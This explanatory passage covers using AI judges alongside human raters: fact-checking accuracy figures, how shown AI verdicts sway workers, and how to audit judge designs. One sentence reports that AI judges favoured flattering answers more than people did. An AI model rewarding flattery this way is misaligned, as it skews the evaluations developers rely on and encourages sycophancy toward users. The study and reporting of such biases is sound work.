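AI judges are most useful when the task has a checkable answer and people judge the cases where the AI is unsure. Jain and colleagues had an AI system and 475 crowd workers check 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the workers' majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Leaving those sentences to the workers raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain on new ones might be a little smaller.

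Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the workers could see search results and quotations that the AI had found. Showing them the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning made them rely on the AI too much. Seeing an AI's verdict influences raters much as seeing a colleague's vote does, while seeing evidence lets them judge for themselves. Once the workers had gained practice, even the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help did harm, so a developer would have to keep testing whether the help still improves accuracy.

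This division of labour helps less when raters judge tone or taste, because there is no trusted answer to show where the AI goes wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that AI judges favoured flattering answers more than people did, and a judge's confidence can be high even when its users don't share its preference.

AI judges make audits much cheaper. Instead of recruiting separate groups of raters, a developer can have one AI judge compare the same two answers with and without the line praising uncertainty, in both orders, and in a fresh conversation each time. Reiter and colleagues recommend comparing at least two defensible designs on the same items before trusting an AI's labels. They also recommend repeating the comparison for each model, because showing six tweets at once raised the share labelled as hate speech in three of their models and lowered it in four.
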